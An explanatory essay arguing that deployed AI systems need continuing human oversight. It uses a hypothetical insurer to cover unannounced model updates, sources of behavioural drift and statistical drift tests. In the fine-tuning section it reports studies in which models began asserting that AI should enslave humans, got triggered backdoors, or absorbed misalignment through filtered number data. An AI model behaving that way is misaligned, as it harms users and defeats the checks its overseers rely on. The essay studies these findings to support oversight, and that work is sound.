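# Why deployed AI systems need continuing human oversight: behavioural drift and unannounced updates

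## What is the argument for continuing human oversight?

Human oversight of an AI system means that specific people are assigned and authorised to check, correct or stop it while it is in use. Organisations commonly test a system before they adopt it, and someone approves it. The argument for continuing oversight is that this approval goes out of date. A system approved in March can behave differently by October, and the organisation may not know.

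### Hosted models, aliases and snapshots

A large language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. A hosted model stays on the computers of the company that runs it, the provider. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell access this way. The customer, or deployer, uses the model in its own product or decisions through an API (application programming interface). The deployer's software sends a request over the internet with the model's name, standing instructions (the system prompt) and the text to work on, and receives an answer. The deployer identifies the model by name and never holds a copy of it.

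A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and uses a hosted model to sort them into three piles: pay, refuse, or refer to staff. Before launch, the insurer tested the model on 2,000 old claims that experienced staff had already decided. The model matched the staff's decisions on 95 per cent of them, and the insurer approved it. Since then, payments and refusals have gone out automatically, and staff have read only the claims referred to them.

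What the insurer approved depends on whether its requests name a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a version that the provider offers as fixed. An alias is a name that stays the same when the provider points it to a newer version. Google Cloud uses the term "auto-updated alias" for some of its own. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions behind the alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, though OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

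Users cannot tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's developer page *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. A version number also does not guarantee that the same model will keep answering requests. Google (2026) released gemini-3.7-flash for general use on 13 August and on 8 October began to route all requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. An insurer that had approved the first model in August would have been using the second eight weeks later without changing its own code.

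Even a true snapshot can change in behaviour. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights behind a model ID, but it reserves the right to change the surrounding systems, such as the safety classifiers, and warns that this occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a company that depends on somebody else's code picks a version, tests it and decides when to move to the next.

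### Evaluation before release and monitoring after it

The insurer's trial on 2,000 old claims was an evaluation before release. Monitoring starts when the system goes live. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement of a system from then on as monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST.

In the trial, the insurer could check the model's answers because its staff had already worked out the right ones. For new claims, it has only the model's answer. If the model wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the insurer never gets a correct answer to compare with the model's. The insurer can keep running its old test claims every night, which is a regression test, to check whether the model still handles last year's claims as it did. But this won't show how the model handles kinds of claims that weren't in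 last year's set.

Oversight also requires the power to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition in which overseers monitor a system and intervene when its operation or output calls for it, and they succeed if harm becomes less likely and less severe. By this definition, tracking a system's refusal rates is not oversight if nobody has the power to act on them.

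### Three forms of human oversight

People can have quite different roles in relation to an AI system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these roles most clearly, by what happens if the person does nothing rather than by how close the person is to the machine.

In the first form, usually called "human in the loop", a person must approve each output, and without that approval there is no decision. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. In the insurer's case, a member of staff would have to confirm every payment and every refusal.

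In the second form, called "on the loop", a person watches and can intervene, but decisions go ahead if the person does nothing. At the insurer, a supervisor would follow the day's decisions as they came through, open any that looked odd, and be able to hold them or halt the whole process.

In the third form, a person audits a sample of past decisions and can withdraw the system. Baum and Laux treat this as a delayed version of being on the loop. They distinguish the two by whether anyone can step in before a decision takes effect, however many hours that takes. If the insurer holds its refusal letters until evening so that a supervisor can pull some out, that is still the second form. If she reviews the files after the letters have gone out, she is doing an audit, which can protect future claimants but can only make amends to those already wrongly refused.

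Sources use the term "human oversight" differently. Baum and Laux use it only for people who correct a process that would otherwise run without them, while the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list in-the-loop approval as one way to achieve it.

Approval of each case is the safest form of oversight in principle, but it is hard to sustain at high volume. At five minutes a claim, checking 1,000 claims a day takes about 83 hours of work, or ten to eleven full-time staff, which leaves the insurer little reason to use the model. At thirty seconds a claim, one person can just about check them all, but will hardly be reading them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that approval of each case decays into rubber-stamping under load, whereas review of overall performance copes with any volume but finds harm to individuals late. It recommends combining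 the forms according to the stakes. The insurer might require approval for refusals above a certain sum and audit the rest.

In practice, oversight is moving away from approval. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) forecasts more periodic review, because it scales better as systems do more on their own. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval as today's default, but many expected to relax it as they gained confidence in their systems. However, that confidence comes from watching a particular version behave well, and the provider may since have replaced it.

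### The argument, premise by premise

The case for continuing oversight runs as follows.

1. The behaviour of a deployed system can change after its approval.
2. The deployer often gets no notice of the change.
3. Automatic checks miss some of the harmful changes.
4. People can catch what the checks miss, or limit the damage.

Therefore approval at launch is not enough, and people must keep overseeing the system.

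Each premise rules out a cheaper arrangement. If the first were false, the insurer would need to approve the model only once. If the second were false, it could wait for notice of each change and then approve the model again. If the third were false, it could rely on its nightly tests alone, and if the fourth were false, it would be paying overseers who made no difference.

The argument also has an unstated premise, that the harm is worth the cost of preventing it. A model that suggests titles for internal memos doesn't need continuing oversight, even though it may satisfy all four stated premises. The "must" in the conclusion applies to systems like the insurer's, where a wrong answer costs somebody money they are owed.

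Premise 1 is the hardest to attack. To refute it for a given system, one would have to show that nothing that shapes its answers changes, including its weights, surrounding software and instructions. A deployer can get close by running a downloadable model on its own machines and leaving everything alone. Even then, the insurance claims the system handles change. After a flood, the insurer receives hundreds of claims of a kind that its 2,000 test claims barely included, so the March approval rested on very little evidence about how the system handles them.

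Premise 2 depends on the word "often". It would be false if providers gave notice before nearly every change that affects answers, and some of the record points that way. OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept the same name, on 28 May. In February, OpenAI also told API customers that it had reworked the software that runs GPT-5.2 without changing the weights. Google listed its 8 October switch in a public changelog. But a changelog helps only the deployers who read it, and an entry dated the day of the switch leaves them no time to test. The history of changes can also be hard to find afterwards. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer is trying to find out when the alias gpt-4o began to point to its current snapshot.

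Direct evidence of unannounced changes is harder to find. Chishti and colleagues report that database code from one Claude model passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They take this to suggest an unseen change in infrastructure. That may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance would explain the result about as well.

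To illustrate premise 3, suppose an update to the insurer's model corrects thirty of its fifty daily errors and introduces twenty new ones. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, so a test that measures only accuracy would show an improvement. But all twenty new errors are refusals of valid burst-pipe claims that the old version would have paid. Researchers call such cases negative flips.

Better tests would catch this problem. Chishti and colleagues recommend sorting test cases by type of risk, setting a threshold for each type, and blocking any update that falls below one. In their own small trial of 25 prompts, code for databases and logins stayed stable across model versions, but tasks that required strictly formatted data went wrong more often. A single overall score could have hidden that difference. Their trial therefore shows that crude automatic checks miss harmful changes and that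 finer ones find some of them. Premise 3 still stands because, as they admit, they wrote their test cases around failures they had thought of and know of no method that guarantees coverage of the rest. Refuting the premise would require such a method, or a long record in live use of checks that let almost nothing harmful through.

Premise 4 makes a modest claim about limiting damage and a much stronger one about catching the change. To limit damage, somebody must be reachable when the complaints arrive and able to halt the refusals and reopen the files. Returning to the old model may not be possible, because since 8 October a request for gemini-3.7-flash gets gemini-3.8-flash. To catch the change, somebody must look at decisions and see that some are wrong. Suppose an auditor at the insurer rereads a random 50 of each day's 1,000 decisions while the twenty wrongful burst-pipe refusals a day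 continue. The chance that at least one of them is in her sample is about 64 per cent on the first day and over 99 per cent within five days. By then 100 people have been wrongly refused, but she has kept the number from reaching 1,000.

That calculation assumes that she recognises every wrong refusal she reads. If she recognises one in ten, because the model's reasons sound convincing and she has 49 other files to get through, the chance of catching the problem in five days drops to about 39 per cent. Evidence that real overseers are bad at recognising wrong decisions, or that they overturn good decisions as often as bad ones, would refute the stronger claim. Gaube and colleagues warn that both failures occur, and that a poorly designed role can leave a person responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

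### Must the overseers be people?

The strongest objection accepts the first three premises: behaviour changes, deployers do not hear of it, and today's automatic checks have gaps. It holds that these are reasons to monitor, but not reasons to have people do the monitoring. The insurer can write more checks, or set a second model to review the first one's refusals, and a second model can read all 1,000 claims where the auditor reads 50. Providers already sell something similar. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI added an automatic review option for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests for permission, as a person would in the first form of oversight.

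One reply is that people will always be involved, since somebody has to choose the thresholds and decide what counts as a wrongful refusal. This is true, but it concedes most of the objection, because setting limits in advance and revising them occasionally is a much smaller job than watching. Baum and Laux class it separately, as anticipatory control.

A better reply is that a person reading a file can notice problems that nobody thought to specify in an automatic check, such as refusals that all come from one housing estate or letters that cite a clause the policy does not contain. A reviewing model might detect such problems too, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first model, particularly if both come from the same provider. It may also change without notice, so premise 1 applies to it as well.

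The strength of this reply depends on whether overseers notice problems, and so on premise 4. If the auditor finds problems that the tests and the second model both missed, the insurer has a reason to keep her. If she agrees with the model 999 times in 1,000 and is wrong the one time she disagrees, premises 1 to 3 still support monitoring, but the insurer should spend her salary on better tests. The insurer can find out which is the case by slipping a few claims it knows were wrongly refused into the fifty she reviews each day and counting how many she sends back.

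## What can change a deployed model's behaviour?

When the insurer sends a claim to its model, the answer depends on the claim, the model's weights, the instructions and settings sent with the request, the provider's machines and safety filters, and any earlier text the software has kept. A change in any of these can change the answer (premise 1). But the insurer can also get two different answers to the same claim when nobody has changed anything, and this variation is not drift.

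### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model does not produce a word directly. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula:

P(i,T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

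Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the top token. Suppose the insurer's model starts each answer with its verdict, and only three tokens have any real chance of being drawn.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
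|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| refuse | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| refer | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

If the insurer submitted this claim 100 times at a temperature of 1, it could expect about 67 payments, 24 refusals and 9 referrals, all from the same model.

Switching sampling off removes one source of variation. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit, a method known as greedy decoding. The claim above should then get "pay" every time, but repeated requests can still produce different answers because computers round their arithmetic.

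A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for the same numbers depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 1,000, 4 and 4 by starting with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Many models run in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, that is about as coarse. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that bfloat16 stores 1.00012 as 1.

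Rounding errors of this size can change which word a model chooses only when the leading candidates have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that diverge at a single word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent. After such a change, a long chain of reasoning can reach a completely different conclusion. The effect nearly disappeared when the team did the calculations in 32-bit arithmetic.

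Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the order of addition differs between identical requests because of batching. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides each sum among the cores of the graphics processor (GPU). The insurer's claim may therefore get a different answer at noon than at three in the morning because other customers send more requests at noon. Yuan and colleagues give another common explanation, that the GPU's many parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. The lab rejects this because a GPU can repeat the same large multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result.

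The lab backed this up by rewriting the routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Before the change, 1,000 greedy answers to one prompt included 80 different texts, and afterwards all 1,000 were identical. The change also slowed processing, with one test job taking 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar success with SGLang, a program for serving models. A company that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower processing, while a customer of a hosted model has to take what the provider offers. Even then, repeatability is guaranteed only while the hardware and software stay the same, since *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists new GPU models, driver versions and software libraries as further sources of numerical change.

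Behavioural drift is a change in the odds that a system gives a particular answer to the same input. If the system answers "pay" to the insurer's claim 67 times in 100 in March and 64 times in 100 in April, chance could explain the difference. A fall to 30 times in 100 in October is too large for chance to explain, so the odds of that answer have changed.

### New weights behind the same name

The new version behind an alias has different weights. It may be the old model after retraining, for instance to close a loophole in its safety rules, or it may be a different model.

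Ordinary training cannot correct one kind of answer and leave the rest alone. It adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the wanted answers more probable, but the model uses many of the same weights for burst pipes, poetry and tax law, so an update that corrects some decisions can spoil others. Developers can test for the side effects they expect, but the experiments on fine-tuning show that side effects can also appear in subjects far from the one the model was trained on.

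### Fine-tuning that spreads beyond its subject

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Providers use it to make new versions, and some sell it to deployers as a service. The insurer might fine-tune a model on several thousand of its old letters so that the model writes in the insurer's house style.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the example answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming were also misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Some asserted that AI should enslave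 humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Fine-tuning the newer GPT-4.1 in the same way produced a rate of about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

As a control, Betley and colleagues trained models in a very similar way on secure code. These models did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning alone did not cause it. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not develop it when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code. They also produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger word appeared in the request, and a deployer whose tests lacked that word would miss the misbehaviour.

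Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent. But the rates vary widely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a 2025 study by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, against 0.07 per cent without it. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models. Most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic, and incorrect data written by humans tended to make models incoherent as well as misaligned. An insurer that trains a model on its own letters should be wary of bad examples, but it has no reason to expect a rate of 20 per cent.

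An older experiment is closer to the insurer's situation, because its training data contained nothing deliberately harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of eleven categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and 31.8 per cent got the worst rating.

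Mixing 250 refusals of harmful requests into the training data cut the rate of harmful responses to 21.8 per cent, but using 1,000 brought no further improvement, with a rate of 22.1 per cent. Qi and colleagues say that the models remained less safe than the original. Harmless data did less damage than a deliberate attack, in which 100 harmful examples pushed the rate to 91.8 per cent. The damage varied by category, and fraud was one of the categories that weakened most consistently, which matters to an insurer considering fine-tuning.

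Researchers are still trying to explain why fine-tuning weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposals. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or it may depend on a small share of the weights, which later training easily overwrites. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that triggers a refusal when a request is harmful. On this view, the model can still refuse but no longer does so when it should, which would explain why safety is easy to lose but can be restored.

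*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training on an unrelated task at first moves a model's weights in directions that barely affect safety, then curves towards directions that affect it more. It predicts that, early in training, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time would multiply the minimum damage by sixteen. A brief fine-tune that passes its safety tests would therefore be poor evidence that a longer one would pass.

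Researchers dispute whether emergent misalignment has the same cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and argues that insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. But Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the same model, which had no safety training to lose, and it also gave misaligned answers. This counts against the erosion account, though not decisively, because the base model answered everything in code and they found it hard to separate misaligned answers from insecure ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, since the supporters of each account have tested it on different models and data. It also cites evidence that insecure code tends to produce attempts to gain control and breaches of privacy, whereas wrong advice produces harmful recommendations, so a deployer who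 tests for only one of these could miss the other.

Inspecting training data can also fail to reveal how it will change a model's behaviour. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which researchers made a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences, which a reader would have had no reason to reject, could still make a model misaligned.

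Providers normally test a retrained model before they release it, so these percentages do not estimate how often real updates do damage. However, the experiments show that testing only the subject of an update can miss its effects elsewhere.

### Edited instructions

Editing the system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The model computes every token of its answer from the system prompt as well as the user's input, so one new sentence can affect every decision from the next request onwards. For example, if an insurer uses a model to assess claims and a manager adds "Refuse claims without a receipt" to the prompt, the model may start refusing customers whose receipts were destroyed in a kitchen fire.

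Instructions about layout can have harmful effects. When Betley and colleagues told their insecure-code model to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, it gave misaligned answers more often. The insurer would probably want a format like this, because its software has to read the verdicts. An ordinary model may not react this way, but to find out, the insurer would have to repeat its tests after changing the format.

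Providers write system prompts too, particularly for their own consumer products. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X got a model with altered instructions.

### The serving stack

The provider's serving stack, the machines and software that run the model, can change the answers even when the trained weights and the prompt stay the same. One cause is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. If a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12, and billions of others are rounded too, every logit shifts slightly. Unlike the noise from batching, this shift persists from one request to the next.

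Such a shift matters most when the model's top choices are almost equally likely. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove that when two tokens tie for first place at a temperature near zero, even a tiny change in the weights can determine which one the model outputs. When one token clearly leads, a small change has no visible effect. A change in the serving stack could therefore leave nearly all of the insurer's decisions the same and flip only those on claims where the model had been almost evenly divided.

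Providers may also quietly switch to quantised versions of their models to cut costs. This is a reasonable concern, but the possibility does not show that it has happened. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The same document shows how ordinary faults can have similar effects. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and a user's follow-up questions were likely to go to the same wrong server. A configuration error sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

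The compiler, which turns a model's code into instructions for a particular chip, caused a subtler problem. Anthropic's code calculated the probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler moved some steps to 32-bit arithmetic to save time. The two sets of steps could then produce different rankings, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the options. At the insurer, this could turn a clear "pay" into a "refuse" with no change to the weights, the instructions or the claim.

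### Settings and safeguards

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting often called reasoning effort controls how much they write. Longer reasoning is slower and costs more, so operators have a motive to reduce it. If the insurer tested its model at high effort and then chose low effort to save money, it is using a configuration it never approved. Kaplan found that a fine-tuned model could look almost unaffected with reasoning on and show clear misalignment with it off. If the insurer's requests leave the setting blank, they use the provider's default, which the provider can change.

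Providers also run safeguards around a model, typically a classifier, which is a smaller model that scores each request or answer for risk. When the score passes a threshold, the system may block the request, alter the answer or send the request to a different model. For example, a classifier might give a risk score of 0.8 to an insurance claim for a garage fire that mentions petrol, a timer and a locked door. With a threshold of 0.9, the usual model handles the claim. If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.7, another model may handle it, or the insurer may get a refusal to discuss arson. The usual model would still handle claims for burst pipes and stolen bicycles, so a regression test that included no suspicious fires would not detect the change.

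### Memory and long conversations

Some products save notes from earlier sessions and insert them before later requests. The model's weights stay fixed, but the text it receives grows. After two claims in which a builder inflated his invoices, an assistant at the insurer might store a note that he does this. Every later customer of that builder would then start at a disadvantage, even though nobody had edited the system prompt.

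Long conversations create another problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the software has to cut or summarise part of it. If it drops an early instruction to refer injury claims to staff, the model may begin to decide them itself. The insurer's trial before launch could not have revealed either fault, because it tested the 2,000 claims one at a time, each with an empty history.

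### When the claims change and the model does not

The model's results can also get worse while its answer to any given claim stays the same. Statisticians describe this using x for the input, here a claim, and y for the correct decision.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes, meaning the mix of claims changes but the right answer to each kind stays the same. Suppose 40 of the insurer's 2,000 trial claims were for flood damage. The model got 28 of those and 1,872 of the other 1,960 right, for a total of 1,900, or 95 per cent. Then a river bursts its banks, and floods account for 300 of each day's 1,000 claims. If the model is still as accurate on each kind of claim, it now gets about 879 right each day, or 88 per cent.

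In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the correct decision for the same claim is different. Say the insurer's policies exclude damage from slow leaks, and in July a court rules that the exclusion is unfair. A claim for rot under a leaking bath may be word for word the same as one from March, but the right answer has changed from "refuse" to "pay". The model wrongly keeps refusing. The nightly regression test would not catch this, because its answer key dates from before the ruling. It would keep marking the refusals correct, and if the provider released a version that followed the ruling, the test would report a fault.

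Neither the flood nor the ruling causes behavioural drift in the strict sense, because the model treats the same kind of claim as before. But the approval is now out of date, and rolling back to an earlier version would not fix that. The insurer needs a new trial with many more flood claims after the flood, and new instructions and a corrected answer key after the ruling.

### Who controls each cause

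The insurer makes some of these changes itself, but knowing about a change is different from knowing what it did.

| Cause | Who controls it | Would the deployer be told? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an alias | Provider | Sometimes, in a changelog, and perhaps only on the day of the switch |
| Fine-tuning | Deployer or provider | The deployer knows about its own fine-tuning, but nobody can announce side effects that no test has found |
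| System prompt | Deployer for its own product, provider for the provider's products | The deployer knows about its own edits if its staff record them; the provider may not announce its edits |
| Batching and rounding | Provider, though the amount of traffic depends on other customers | No, because conditions vary from one request to the next |
| Precision, hardware, routing and compilers | Provider | Sometimes, as when OpenAI announced new serving software for GPT-5.2; faults come to light only after someone finds them |
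| Reasoning effort and other settings | Deployer, or provider where the deployer accepts the default | The deployer knows what it has set, but has to follow the provider's documentation for changes to defaults |
| Safeguards | Provider | Not necessarily; Anthropic gives a general warning that changes may affect behaviour |
| Memory and long context | Users and whoever runs the software that stores the text | No, but the deployer can keep a record if it runs that software |
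| Covariate shift | Nobody | No, though the deployer can count the kinds of claim it receives |
| Concept shift | Courts, legislators or the deployer itself | Usually the new rule is public or internal knowledge, but someone has to realise that it affects the model |

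## How can a customer tell a real change from ordinary variation?

The insurer cannot see most of these causes from outside, but it can send the model the same claims in March and in October and compare the answers. Some answers will differ even if the model has not changed, so the insurer first needs to know how much difference to expect.

### Comparing the model with itself

A null test measures ordinary variation. One evening in March, the insurer runs its 2,000 test claims through the model twice in a row, with the settings it uses for live claims. Suppose the model gets 40 claims right in the first run but wrong in the second, and another 38 wrong in the first but right in the second. The total number of correct answers has fallen by only 2, but anyone who looked only at the 40 new errors might think the provider had made the model worse.

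These numbers are realistic. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time.

If chance alone decides which way each of the 78 claims flips, the net change has a standard deviation of √78, or about 9 claims. About 95 per cent of null tests will then show a net change of no more than 17 claims, or 0.9 of a percentage point. When the insurer runs the set again in October, the model gets 120 claims wrong that it got right in March, and 40 right that it had got wrong. The net loss is 80 claims, or four percentage points, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

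A null test on a single evening can understate ordinary variation, because conditions on the provider's servers vary. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances, its scores differed by up to about 3 points, though one gap nearly disappeared when he excluded replies that took no clear position. The insurer can't choose its server, so it should repeat the null test at different hours and on different days. But the longer it waits between runs, the less sure it can be that the provider hasn't changed the model.

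### How many claims does a test need?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for calculating the uncertainty in language model test scores. The standard error of an accuracy score p on n independent cases is √(p(1−p)/n). For the insurer's model, which scored 95 per cent on 2,000 claims, this is about half a percentage point, so its true accuracy on such claims is probably between 94 and 96 per cent. The insurer cautiously assumes 94 per cent and wants to catch a fall to 90, which would mean about 40 more wrong decisions a day.

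It then has to choose two error rates. The significance level is how often the test reports a change when there is none, and the power is how often it catches a real change of the chosen size. The usual choices are 5 per cent and 80 per cent. If the insurer draws a fresh set of claims for each run, the number it needs per run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.04² ≈ 720

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket represents the noise in the two scores, and 0.04 is the fall the insurer wants to detect. With only 100 claims per run, the test would detect this fall less than one time in five. Smaller falls need much larger samples. For example, detecting a drop from 94 to 92 per cent takes about 2,550 claims per run.

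Using the same claims both times is cheaper. Some claims are easy and some are hard, and in two separate samples the insurer may draw more hard ones the second time. Pairing removes that source of noise, because the insurer compares each claim only with itself. Suppose, as in October, that 6 per cent of claims go from right to wrong and 2 per cent from wrong to right. The calculation becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04²) / 0.04² ≈ 385

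The insurer can also ask for several answers to each claim and average them. In Miller's 198-question example, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that randomness in models' answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging out that randomness can let a paired test detect differences several times smaller.

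Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless the model runs at zero in use. At a temperature of 1, the insurer's model pays the example claim 67 times in 100, but at zero it would pay nearly every time. If an update cut that rate in use to 55 in 100, the model would still pay at zero, so the test would show no change.

All these formulas assume independent cases. If 300 of the 2,000 test claims come from one storm and repeat the same surveyor's phrases, the model may get most of them right or most of them wrong, so the insurer learns less from them than it would from 300 unrelated claims. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error.

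### False alarms

When nothing has changed, a nightly test at the 5 per cent level gives about 18 false alarms a year, roughly half of them apparent improvements. If someone spends a day investigating each one, the insurer loses about 18 working days a year. A threshold of 0.1 per cent cuts this to about one false alarm in three years, but the test then needs more claims to be as likely to detect a real change.

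| Claims used | Significance level | Claims per run | False alarms a year, run nightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh set each time | 5% | 720 | 18 |
| The same set each time | 5% | 385 | 18 |
| A fresh set each time | 0.1% | 1,560 | 0.4 |
| The same set each time | 0.1% | 840 | 0.4 |

*All four rows give an 80 per cent chance of catching a fall from 94 to 90 per cent.*

The insurer already has 2,000 test claims, enough to use the strict threshold. It should average several March runs for its baseline, to reduce the effect of chance in any one run. If it used a single run that happened to score a point too high, every later night would start a point down, and false alarms would come in clusters.

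Testing each kind of claim separately increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten kinds, each tested at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given night is about 40 per cent. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, re-analyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after this kind of correction.

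A nightly test that detects no change does not prove that nothing has changed. Suppose the system does worse on 45 claims and better on 39, a net loss of 0.3 percentage points. The 90 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about half a point. The insurer can then report that any fall on this set is probably smaller than a point, which is more useful to decision-makers than "no change detected".

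### Testing for change without an answer key

The insurer can also test for change without knowing the right verdict on every test claim, by checking whether the model still produces the same spread of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a formal test of whether two endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests for a particular model) have the same output distribution. A customer of a closed model can use this test to compare an endpoint's current answers with answers saved from it at an earlier date.

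In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues send 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage to continue, and collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. They compare answers to the same prompt position by position and count the matches. In simplified form, the distance between the two sides is

average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B

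Suppose two March answers match in 30 of 50 positions on average, two October answers match in 32, and a March answer matches an October answer in 24. The distance is 30 + 32 − (2 × 24) = 14. If nothing had changed, answers from different months would match about as often as answers from the same month, and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 14, the insurer can shuffle the March and October labels many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of 14 or more, it rejects the idea that the two distributions are the same.

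In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that makes their text recognisable). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. When a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, the test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, which is more evidence that training on one subject changes answers on others.

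Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Because Meta publishes the weights, they could run the original models for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the originals. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

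A model's outputs can change in distribution without getting worse. On a set of coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance separating two models' output distributions and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.392, meaning that distance accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy difference). Some pairs were far apart because both models failed, but in different ways. At the insurer, a new version that wrote shorter refusal letters but decided every claim as before could fail the equality test.

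A pass also applies only to the prompts in the test. If the insurer tested only with Wikipedia passages, it would learn little about how the model responds to prompts about suspicious garage fires. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method to check unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify faithful service.

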